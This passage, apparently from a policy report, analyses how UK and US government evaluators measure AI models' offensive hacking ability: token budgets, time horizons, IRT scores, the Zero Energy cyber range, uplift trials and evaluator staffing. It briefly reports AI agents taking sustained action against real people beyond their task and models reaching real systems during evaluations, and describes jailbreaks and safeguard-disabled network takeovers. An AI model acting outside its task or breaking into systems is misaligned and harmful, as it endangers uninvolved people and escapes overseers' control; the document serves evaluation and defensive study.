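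McFadyen and colleagues checked whether AISI's token budgets were large enough. They compared each model's score at the maximum budget with its score at half that budget, and counted a model as still improving if its score was rising at a rate of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On the narrow tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five were still improving at 100 million. Of the other two, Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, and Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps.

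AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A criminal gang could afford dozens of such runs, and a state could afford thousands. Public evaluators could probably learn more about what a determined attacker might do by spending more on each test, which requires no secrets.

Token budgets are also easy to misread, because evaluators count tokens differently. AISI adds up everything the model reads and writes. A model working through a long task rereads its earlier work at every step, so most of this total is repetition. CAISI counts written tokens in full, but counts only 23% of the tokens the model reads for the first time, plus 2% of everything it reads, including repeats. Suppose a model writes 200,000 tokens and reads 20 million, of which 1 million are new and the rest are repeats. AISI would count 20.2 million tokens, while CAISI would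 count 200,000 + 230,000 + 400,000 = 830,000. CAISI's budget of 1 million weighted tokens for hacking puzzles is therefore much closer to AISI's 50 million than it looks.

Evaluators often choose not to do everything they could to get a model's best performance. McFadyen and colleagues kept their methods simple so that others could reproduce them. They let models submit many answers and summarized the older parts of long records, but didn't design special tools for each test. On the cyber tasks, models also learned whether they had succeeded, which helps them decide when to keep trying. Using the same setup for every model makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't guarantee that each model performs equally close to its best. A newer model may gain more from a large budget or better tools, so a test with a small budget or simple tools can make the gap between two generations look too small.

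A test gives only a lower bound on a model's hacking ability, which matters most when an evaluator wants to reassure people. One convincing run is enough to show that a model can take over a network, but to report that it can't, the evaluator must argue that no plausible attacker would get more out of the model than the evaluator did. That argument is hardest to make about a foreign intelligence service, because an evaluator without operational secrets can only guess at its tools.

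### Time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. It puts models of very different ability on one scale. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes, meaning it would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resembled those in AISI's narrow suite.

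To estimate a horizon, AISI assigns each narrow task a human completion time. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. It then records how often the model solves each task. Success usually falls as tasks get longer, so an evaluator can fit a curve to the results and find the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, a separate study, fits logistic (S-shaped) curves and uses a 50% success rate instead. It combines five sets of tasks, from commands that take a few seconds to puzzles that take many hours, because tasks of similar length would not determine the curve well.

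After doing this for several models, AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best model at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it put the figure at 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when models trained to reason step by step appeared. The difference is larger than it may look:

- Doubling every 8 months means growth of 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times a year.
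- Doubling every 4.7 months means growth of 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9 times a year.

Starting from 16 minutes, a model would reach 45 minutes after a year at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one. After two years, the time would be 8 times as long at the slower rate and about 34 times as long at the faster one.

AISI describes the change as an acceleration but doesn't attribute it to a single cause. The choice of success rate can't explain it, because the November estimate was 8 months at both 50% and 80%. The most likely reason is that strong models released over the winter, including Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex, scored above the old trend and made the fitted curve steeper. The starting date may matter too, since leaving out a period of slow early progress would also make the curve steeper. Although the fit includes few models, AISI found that the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and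 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

A similar trend has appeared in software engineering, where the research organization METR measures time horizons. AISI calculated from METR's work that these horizons have doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. This makes it less likely that the cyber trend is a quirk of AISI's puzzles.

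These estimates depend heavily on the token budget. AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task to compare new models with old ones, and it acknowledges that this understates what they can do. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports a later AISI analysis that allowed 50 million. With that budget, the horizon doubled every 40 to 50 days, instead of every 67 to 91. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so the measured pace of progress depends partly on the budget the evaluator chooses.

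AISI's suite also has too few hard tasks. Only six take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Even with the lower budget, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. These models' horizons are long, but AISI can't use the suite to determine whether they are closer to a day or a month.

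If AISI could time the NSA's best hackers and found them twice as fast as its own experts on every task, every model's horizon would be half as long, because a task that now counts as 16 minutes would count as 8. The doubling time would stay the same unless the hackers' advantage varied with task length. If they were especially fast on long tasks, for example, progress would look slower.

### CAISI's combined score

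CAISI has a different way to put models on one scale. In 2025 it mostly reported a percentage for each test. For example, CAISI found that GPT-5 solved 73.5% of the tasks in Cybench, a public set of puzzles, while the original version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 solved 16.7%. Percentages are easy to understand but hard to compare over time. Evaluators have to replace tests as models master them, so 40% on a new test may reflect more ability than 70% on an old one.

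CAISI now combines the results with a method inspired by Item Response Theory, which psychologists developed to grade exams. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ (theta), and each task has a difficulty δ (delta). The probability *p* that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − θ))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its probability of solving the task is 50%. That probability approaches 100% as the model gets better and 0% as the task gets harder. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of many models on many tasks. It can then compare two models that were given different tests, as long as other results link those tests.

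The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. The odds are exp(θ − δ), so a fixed increase in ability always multiplies them by the same amount. CAISI scales its scores so that 400 points multiply the odds by ten. If a model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model with 400 more points has odds of 10 to 1, so it solves the task with probability 10/11, or about 91%. If the weaker model solves a task 10% of the time, its odds are 1 to 9. The stronger model's odds are 10 to 9, a probability of about 53%.

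In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI gave that model a score of 800 and GPT-5.5 a score of 1260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times higher, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time. But these scores give equal weight to hacking, mathematics, science, software engineering and abstract reasoning. The separate cyber score that CAISI calculated in its later assessment of GLM-5.2 is more relevant to hacking. It put that model about level with Opus 4.6.

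The formula assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. The results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 show that this is only roughly true, even within hacking:

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's expert puzzles | 68.6% | 71.4% | Digital Watch |
| CTF-Archive | 65.6% | 70.5% | CAISI |
| ExploitBench | 57.2% | 40.7% | CAISI |
| The Last Ones, full attacks | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | AISI |
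| Cooling Tower, full attacks | 3 of 10 | none | AISI |

CTF-Archive is a set of 285 difficult puzzles that CAISI adapted from a university's training platform. ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed, tests exploit building in more depth. It gives the model 41 recent vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, along with the patches that fix them, and measures how powerful an exploit the model can build from each. GPT-5.5 did slightly better on both sets of puzzles, while Mythos Preview did much better at building exploits and carrying out long attacks. (The range results come from the newer version of Mythos Preview.) Which model is the better hacker depends on the kind of hacking you care about, and a combined score partly reflects how many tasks of each kind the evaluator included.

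Another concern, raised in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), is that the standard statistical tools for this method were developed for human exams. AI evaluations typically have far fewer test-takers and far more questions, and the models' abilities may fall into clusters. CAISI used 35 models to calculate its overall scores, while a school exam might have thousands of students.

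If a single ability explained success at all hacking tasks, as the formula assumes, an agency's secret tasks shouldn't change the ranking of models much. They would make the scores more precise and could separate models that do well on all the public tasks. They would matter a great deal if models had strengths or weaknesses on them that the public tasks don't reveal. The difference between the puzzle and exploit results suggests that this could happen, but nobody can measure the effect without running the secret tasks.

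### The gap between closed and open-weight models

AISI also measures how far open-weight models are behind the best closed ones. People who download an open-weight model can often strip out its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw it. Defenders can use the gap to estimate roughly how long they have before an ability that companies now control becomes available to anyone.

AISI estimates how far open-weight models trail closed ones by comparing the release dates of models with similar results. On 70 of the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as good as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the ranges it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI put the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. CAISI, with mostly different tests, also found GLM-5.2's cyber ability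 similar to that of Opus 4.6. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, overtook GLM-5.2 in July but was still well behind the best American models.

AISI considers its range results weaker evidence here than its puzzle results, because it has only a few ranges. It is also unclear whether a model that stalls halfway through a range lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. For example, when DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI simply retried until it complied.

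The cost of running these models is also falling. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attack on a range cost $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as the other two, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

An agency's secrets would hardly change this comparison. But the agency might know who is downloading the open-weight models and what they are doing with them, which AISI's tests were not meant to measure.

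## How close are the tests to real attacks?

Until recently, skeptics could fairly easily dismiss AISI's cyber ranges as unrealistic. The networks had weak defenses and nobody monitoring them, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The designers had also built in a route to the goal, so success was always possible. AISI's own staff had made similar complaints about simpler tests. In his February 2025 talk, Ghanem listed poor representation of defensive monitoring as one failing of capture-the-flag puzzles.

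Meanwhile, models were becoming too capable for the tests to measure. In the summer of 2026, David Slater, a co-founder of Mandia's company Armadin, said its AI agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reports that by late 2025 the company considered those benchmarks "totally saturated", meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to be informative. Armadin sells AI attack testing, and its agents had extra training and help from human experts, so ordinary models probably couldn't have done the same at the time. But Stanford's 2026 AI Index also reports that tests meant to last for years were becoming saturated in months.

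Slater also thought testers were still very far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. An unrealistic test can still rank models correctly, so this is a different problem from saturation, in which all the models pass and even a realistic test can't rank them. AISI needed a range that was both harder and more like a real company.

### Zero Energy

On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from such a range, called Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether a model could find its own way through a company network with a professionally reviewed security design and no deliberately planted route.

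*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with three separately administered parts, for corporate work, management and research. Administrators had a dedicated workstation for sensitive tasks, the network signed or encrypted its internal traffic, and security software ran on the machines. Each model started with a computer connected to the network but no login for it. AISI told the model to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part and gave it no other guidance.

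AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also reports AISI's view that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. That model's median run used 73.1 million tokens, fewer than the 100 million that AISI had allowed on The Last Ones, its earlier, easier range.

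Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable on this network. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of such a streak, so Astra's true success rate on this network is probably above 78%. But because all twelve runs were on the same network, they are much weaker evidence of how often the model would succeed on a different one.

AISI also reported that both Astra models did "original and experimental security research", which it had not seen on its ranges before. The models formed hypotheses about the defenses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. This matters for the objection about planted routes because a model can follow a planted route without such research, by recognizing a known weakness and applying a known method.

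AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as writing that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The best models already pass Zero Energy, so a pass-or-fail result no longer distinguishes between them, but time and cost still do. GPT-6.2 Astra was almost three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra.

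AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's safety framework. Under that framework, a model can reach this level in two ways. One is to find zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them, with no human help. The other is to devise and carry out a novel attack from start to finish on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy is relevant to the second way, and how well it supports the rating depends on how hardened the target was.

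### How much do the limits matter?

The most damaging limit came from an error in the router's configuration. AISI meant the models to start outside the company and break into its external machines first, but the error let them reach protected internal services directly. Although they still had no login, AISI says they effectively began with a foothold inside. Zero Energy is therefore good evidence that the models can take over a carefully designed network from the inside, but weak evidence that they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

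The comparison with The Last Ones still holds, because models began with a foothold there too. The mistake arguably also made the test more realistic, since real companies misconfigure routers and intruders exploit the errors. The NCSC's help with the architecture evidently didn't prevent the mistake, which isn't surprising, because a well-designed network can still be configured wrongly.

AISI had also turned off some Windows protections, including Credential Guard, which isolates login secrets from the rest of the system. These protections use virtualization and didn't work well on AISI's computers, which were themselves virtual machines. Turning them off could matter a lot, because intruders often use stolen logins to move between machines. With the protections on, the models might have failed, taken longer or found another way.

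The older software matters less. The systems had security updates only from before September 2026, so they were missing more than two months of fixes when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, so a company that installs updates within days would have been a harder target. But many organizations are months behind, and Zero Energy may represent them quite well in this respect.

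The lack of a security team makes it hardest to apply the result to a well-run company. The models succeeded despite Zero Energy's automated security software, but no person or AI system was investigating alerts and shutting the intruder out. A median run of 15.4 hours would give a competent team a good chance to intervene, if someone was on duty and noticed. The models might also have behaved differently if they had needed to hide. AISI gave them only the goal, with no instruction to avoid detection, so the runs don't show how well they could have avoided it.

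The network was also small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old, forgotten systems that accumulate in most organizations. AISI acknowledges that a network without cloud services is unusual today. The range could be easier to attack than a real company's network because there was less to search through, or harder because there were no employees to trick and fewer neglected machines to break into. AISI says it can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than its earlier ranges, and comparing it with a typical company would be more difficult still.

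Because of other limits, the tests may understate what the models can do. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve them. AISI also counted gaining administrative control as a pass, so it didn't test whether a model could keep its access or do any damage.

A single pass-or-fail range can also exaggerate the difference between two models. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra solved it every time. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also compares them on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that use real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on the easy challenges, 30% on the medium and 39% on the hard, up from 14%, 15% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges, labeled Elite. Astra's improvement is large, but smaller than the Zero Energy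 results suggest. That range's difficulty probably happened to fall between the two models' abilities.

Irregular's results also show that tests on real systems are not yet saturated. Both models did better on the challenges labelled hard than on those labelled medium. Either there are too few challenges to give a stable ordering, or what humans find hard is a poor guide to what models find hard. The second possibility would be a problem for any evaluator, including an intelligence agency, that relies on its experts to judge difficulty.

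### What the NCSC concluded

On the day AISI published its results, the British government gave its advice in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, a blog post by Peter Haigh. The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" but said that it was not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* sets out its other conclusions:

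- It is "possible – perhaps likely" that a proportion of UK company networks would fall to the latest models, especially networks that don't meet the government's Cyber Essentials standard or its Cyber Assessment Framework.
- Defenders would probably be able to detect such attacks.
- Open-weight models will likely have comparable abilities during 2027, assuming that they remain four to six months behind the best closed models.
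- Any organization whose analysis of its cyber risks dates from 2025 or earlier should assume that it is out of date.

The NCSC told organizations to take whatever they could off the internet, replace old systems they couldn't patch or monitor, and install updates on the rest "within hours (rather than days)". This advice would be sound even if Zero Energy had been somewhat too easy.

AISI could not have reached the first conclusion from its range alone, because doing so requires knowing what British company networks are like. The NCSC is better placed to know this, since it advises organizations and helps them after attacks. As part of GCHQ, it may also have secret information, but readers can't tell whether any of it influenced the conclusion. The conclusion is also vague, because "a proportion" could mean 2% of networks or 60%, and the NCSC gave no figure that anyone could later check.

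The NCSC also sees real attacks, which are less sophisticated than the test. As late as September 2026, there had been no rise in cyberattacks comparable to the surge in patches. In November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. But Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that these attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that their AI agents used tools already available to a typical attacker. AI was making the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

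Something similar happened by accident over the summer, when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. Most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. A test of the attacks that organizations currently face would be easier than Zero Energy in most ways, although people usually take realism to mean more difficulty. It would include many poorly defended targets and measure how many a model could break into per day or per dollar. Evaluators don't need secrets to build that test, because the weaknesses are already public.

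### Does the credit belong to the model?

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that common measures of offensive ability overstate harm and credit the model with what its surrounding software does. They support each claim with an experiment.

To test whether measures overstate harm, they had a group of small AI models try to get GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 to produce dangerous content about explosives, phishing and hacking. Each target faced 225 attempts. GPT-4o and Claude then judged each other's responses, and one of the researchers read every response that the AI judge had counted as a success:

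| Target | Successes according to the AI judge | Responses with usable harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 137 (60.9%) | 103 (45.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90 (40.0%) | 0 |

The AI judge had often given Claude credit for a well-organized refusal. A single person checked the responses and kept no record of individual decisions, so the exact figures are uncertain. Riegler and colleagues also had three automated graders apply a published scoring guide. All three rated GPT-4o's responses as harmful much more often than Claude's, although they rated some of Claude's as harmful too. Both models were old when the paper came out.

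This criticism mostly doesn't apply to cyber ranges. A model either has administrative control of the research network or it doesn't, and no one would mistake a polite refusal for control. The problem is more serious for tests of safeguards and for tests that rely on someone's judgment of a written answer, such as AISI's probing of whether a model's malware is any good. An evaluator can reduce the problem by having people check a sample of the answers or by running the code.

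The experiment on how much credit the model deserves is more relevant. Riegler and colleagues built a system for finding software flaws around a very small model, with 1.2 billion parameters. The system also included software that looked for suspicious patterns, a collection of exploits prepared by hand, and a tool that checked whether a program crashed. The full system found all 9 flaws the researchers had planted. Without the handmade parts, the model caused no crashes, though it pointed to the right line of code for 2 of the flaws. Reporting the full system's result as the model's own ability would have greatly overstated what the model could do.

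Governments have arguably already run into this problem. In June 2026 a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone for about three weeks. Anthropic understood the order to be a response to a jailbreak that essentially asked a model to read code and fix its flaws. The company replied that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The underlying dispute was about how much the model and the jailbreak added to what people could already do, and there was no agreed way to measure this.

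AISI usually gives every model the same simple scaffold, without a stock of prepared exploits. If it did so on Zero Energy, the scaffold can't explain why GPT-6 Astra succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol failed. The Astra models also built some of their tools themselves. An evaluator can test the scaffold's effect by removing parts of it and running the test again, as Riegler and colleagues did.

By their argument, AISI may also be *underestimating* what attackers could do. They cite AgentFlow, a project that automatically improves a model's scaffold, the software around it. With an open-weight model, AgentFlow found ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser, and the browser's maker confirmed all of them. On a separate benchmark of 89 tasks, the same model's success rate ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on the scaffold. If scaffolds matter that much, an attacker with a better one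 than AISI's could get considerably more out of the same model.

### People with and without a model

AISI didn't use Zero Energy to measure how much the models would help a human attacker. It had already commissioned RAND to study this question with weaker models and lower-skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 157 participants, run between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants attempted three attack chains that covered networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

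The researchers found little clear benefit from access to AI. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without it, and most of the estimated effects on completion were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Most of the help to novices came on the first questions, which the researchers interpret as AI giving people the basic skills or motivation to start. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't significant either.

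A statistically insignificant result is weak evidence that the models were harmless. Even if all 157 participants had attempted the same challenge and about half had succeeded, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would have been about 16 percentage points either way. The novices were only some of the participants, so their margin would be wider, and a real 18-point effect could easily fail to reach significance. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, so only a very large effect could have shown up there.

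Half of the trial participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those participants had to follow up at least three times. The trial therefore measured uplift from models with their safeguards on. AISI's range results come from models with their cyber safeguards off, so neither result can substitute for the other.

The larger problem is that uplift studies are slow. By the time RAND published this one, on May 28, 2026, Mythos Preview had already completed The Last Ones, and none of the models in the trial were close to that level. For models that can act alone, testing the model by itself may now be a reasonable substitute for an uplift study. The Astra models needed only a goal, so a novice who had no hope of solving Zero Energy unaided could presumably solve it by typing in that goal, with a version without safeguards and a suitable scaffold. The novice's uplift on that task would be close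 to the maximum.

That reasoning doesn't apply to experts, who may be able to do the task without AI. How well the best state hackers do without AI is a secret, and a larger version of RAND's trial wouldn't reveal it.

### A trial on real code

The British government has also tried out models on its own software. Its *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly sessions in which teams from nine government organizations used AI to search their public code for vulnerabilities, with help from AISI and the NCSC. The teams made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding. Some were critical weaknesses that could have exposed data or let an outsider run code. They fixed all the critical ones and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

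This is more realistic than any range, because nobody designed the flaws for a test and the code had been checked extensively before publication. It is weaker evidence in other ways. The government didn't say how many of the findings were both new and serious, and it acknowledged that existing protections already dealt with some of them. No group searched the same code without AI. The £32 covers the tokens but not the experts who planned the searches and checked the results, who may well have cost much more. Finding a weakness is also only one part of an attack.

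The teams concluded that "the model matters less than how it's used", and that many models at or near the frontier did about equally well at scanning code. On Zero Energy, by contrast, one OpenAI model failed every time and its successors never failed. The difference is probably that the teams divided the work into small steps and had people check the results. A weaker model can do well when humans have done the planning. On Zero Energy the model had to plan for itself over many hours, so its ability mattered much more. This fits Riegler and colleagues' argument, and it means that a model's rank on a range may be a poor guide to its value to a skilled team with good tools.

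### How much of the gap comes from missing secrets?

Very little of the gap between the tests and real attacks seems to come from a lack of operational secrets, judging by the limits that AISI lists. Hiring a security team to defend Zero Energy would take money, but commercial firms do this kind of work every day. Twelve runs at the median of 15.4 hours would require about 185 hours of monitoring, and the runs cost only about $2,000. Fixing the router and getting the missing Windows protections to work are engineering problems. Adding cloud services would probably require a provider's cooperation, and a larger network would take longer than five months to build. An intelligence agency that wanted the same improvements would face most of the same work.

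Safety also limits how realistic a test can be. AISI used to give its agents internet access because real attackers have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident in which some agents used that access to take sustained action against real people, well outside their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring runs as they happened, with support from the NCSC. The models tested on Zero Energy had no internet access. As models become more capable, it will get harder to give them realistic conditions without endangering anyone, and operational secrets won't help much with that.

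Operational secrets matter more for claims about what states could do with a model. An intelligence agency could say how much better its own tools are than AISI's scaffold, how its best operators would do on Zero Energy, and whether the security team in a future version of the test was as good as those at the companies its rivals target. Without this information, AISI can still establish that a model can take over a network like Zero Energy, but not how much the model would help a foreign intelligence service.

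Zero Energy may also differ from real networks in some important way that AISI doesn't know about. The NCSC's review makes this less likely, at least for the design of the defenses. But the NCSC is a defensive body, and GCHQ's attackers might know of a difference they would rather not reveal to the companies and governments reading AISI's report.

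## Can public bodies get people who know how to attack?

AISI can learn some of what GCHQ's attackers know from people who have done similar work. It can hire them, borrow them from other parts of government, or pay a private firm that employs them. The results depend partly on money, and Britain spends far more on this than the United States does.

### Money and pay

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes roughly 100 AISI employees, who came from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI has less than a third as many staff and about a sixth of the funding. IFP, a think tank in Washington, calculates that CAISI had about $15 million for fiscal year 2026: $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan. The two bodies'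 recruitment pages, AI Security Institute's *Careers* and NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, supply the last two rows of this table:

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | £66m (about $89m) | about $15m |
| Staff | more than 100 technical staff | less than a third of AISI's total |
| Top of the ordinary pay range | £145,000 (about $195,000) | $195,200 |
| Who can apply for technical jobs | almost any nationality | US citizens |
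| Technical vacancies in fall 2026 | none | none |

The funding gap is probably growing. In October the British government promised AISI another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. CAISI's loan covered only fiscal years 2025 and 2026. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press story on ABC News, puts CAISI's funding at $10 million a year. The White House had asked Congress for $27 million for 2027.

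NIST describes CAISI's teams only as small, but IFP's figures allow a rough estimate. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $10 million to $15 million would pay for 29 to 43 people, with nothing left for computing or contractors. If the six teams NIST lists were all the same size, the cyber team would have five to seven people, plus anyone other agencies lent it.

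CAISI's small staff had completed more than 40 evaluations of models before release by May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Transformer reports that the center is widely regarded as having some of the best technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work. But a team this small can't easily absorb departures. The White House removed a new director, Collin Burns, after four days in April, and his replacement resigned within months. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that three senior officials would move to the White House.

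The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays well by British civil service standards. Its *Expression of Interest*, a job advert for its cyber team, lists five levels with pay from £65,000 to £145,000. At the top level, £76,475 is base salary and the other £68,525 is a "technical allowance", which lets AISI exceed normal government pay but doesn't count toward the pension.

The closest published comparison is probably a new Offensive Security Unit at The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The unit will work with government to design and assess new AI-enabled attacks. The institute advertised the team leader's job at £70,179 to £85,000 on a two-year contract, and a more junior job in the unit at £45,505 to £51,465. AISI's lowest technical salary is well above the junior job's range. American evaluators have no such pay advantage over the NSA, which pays most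 of its civilians on a scale that parallels the ordinary federal one.

AI companies pay much more than either government. The New York Times reports that many AISI employees turned down packages worth millions of dollars. Few penetration testers, who break into clients' systems by invitation, get offers like that, so AISI can probably compete better for hackers than for AI researchers. It may still struggle to hire very experienced hackers. Another AISI advert lists a penetration tester with at least one year's experience as an example of a suitable background, while AISI's expert-level puzzles are meant to require more than ten years' experience.

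### Clearances and lifelong secrecy

A security clearance is a government's decision, after a background check, that it can trust someone with secrets. AISI's cyber team requires only Britain's baseline check, which covers identity, criminal record and the right to work. It strongly prefers people who could also pass a counter-terrorist check, and asks for a higher clearance only in exceptional cases. The counter-terrorist check and the next level, Security Clearance, usually require at least two years' recent residence in the UK. Developed Vetting, which people need for regular access to top secret material, usually requires ten years' residence. It includes a long interview about the applicant's finances and private life, and often takes several months.

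In the United States, an investigation for a top secret clearance can cover ten years of an applicant's life and often takes more than six months. The NSA also gives applicants a polygraph test. CAISI requires US citizenship, as clearances normally do, but its evaluations are unclassified.

AISI asks for so little that it can recruit people whom GCHQ would have to reject. Xander Davies, who leads a team that tries to defeat models' safeguards, is a 25-year-old American who joined after studying at Harvard. A ten-year residence rule would normally exclude someone with his background. His team recently got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. That work depends on knowing how AI models behave, which a career in intelligence doesn't necessarily teach.

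The drawback is that AISI can't show secrets to most of its staff. A few cleared employees could read an agency's account of a real intrusion, but they couldn't explain it to an uncleared colleague building the test.

Former operators face a similar problem for life. Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for former intelligence agency staff to disclose, without permission, any information about intelligence that they learned through the job. Prosecutors don't have to show that the disclosure did harm. In the United States, former NSA employees must submit what they write about their work for government review before publishing it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take the profits from a former CIA officer's book because he had skipped a review he had agreed to, although the government hadn't claimed that the book contained classified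 information.

Suppose a former GCHQ hacker joins AISI and helps build a cyber range. She can use any technique that commercial testers use, but she can't include an undisclosed vulnerability or copy the network of a real target. Other cases are less clear. She may know from secret operations how long companies take to notice an intruder, and want AISI's simulated defenders to react at the same speed. Although the number looks harmless, she learned it at GCHQ. She could leave it out, or ask GCHQ for permission to use it, which would give the agency some control over a public test.

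She could also say that the simulated defenders seem too slow, without saying why. AISI would then benefit from her experience, but neither its other staff nor its readers could check her reasoning. Such advice is still useful when AISI can confirm it another way, for example by asking companies that investigate break-ins.

### What AISI gets from GCHQ and the NCSC

It is unclear how many staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) have hacked for the state. The New York Times says some came from intelligence agencies, but not what they did there. On its *About* page, AISI says its policy, operations and strategy teams have experience in the "national security community", while its technical staff come from industry, academic and nonprofit labs. Some of the technical staff may well have hacked for the state, but AISI doesn't advertise it.

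The institute's best-known link to GCHQ was Adam Beaumont, who came from the agency but no longer leads the institute. By late November the institute's directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

AISI also takes people on secondment, meaning that they work there while still employed elsewhere. A hacker on secondment from GCHQ would have fresher knowledge than one who left years ago, and would still have a clearance. But the hacker would expect to go back, so might hesitate to publish anything GCHQ disliked.

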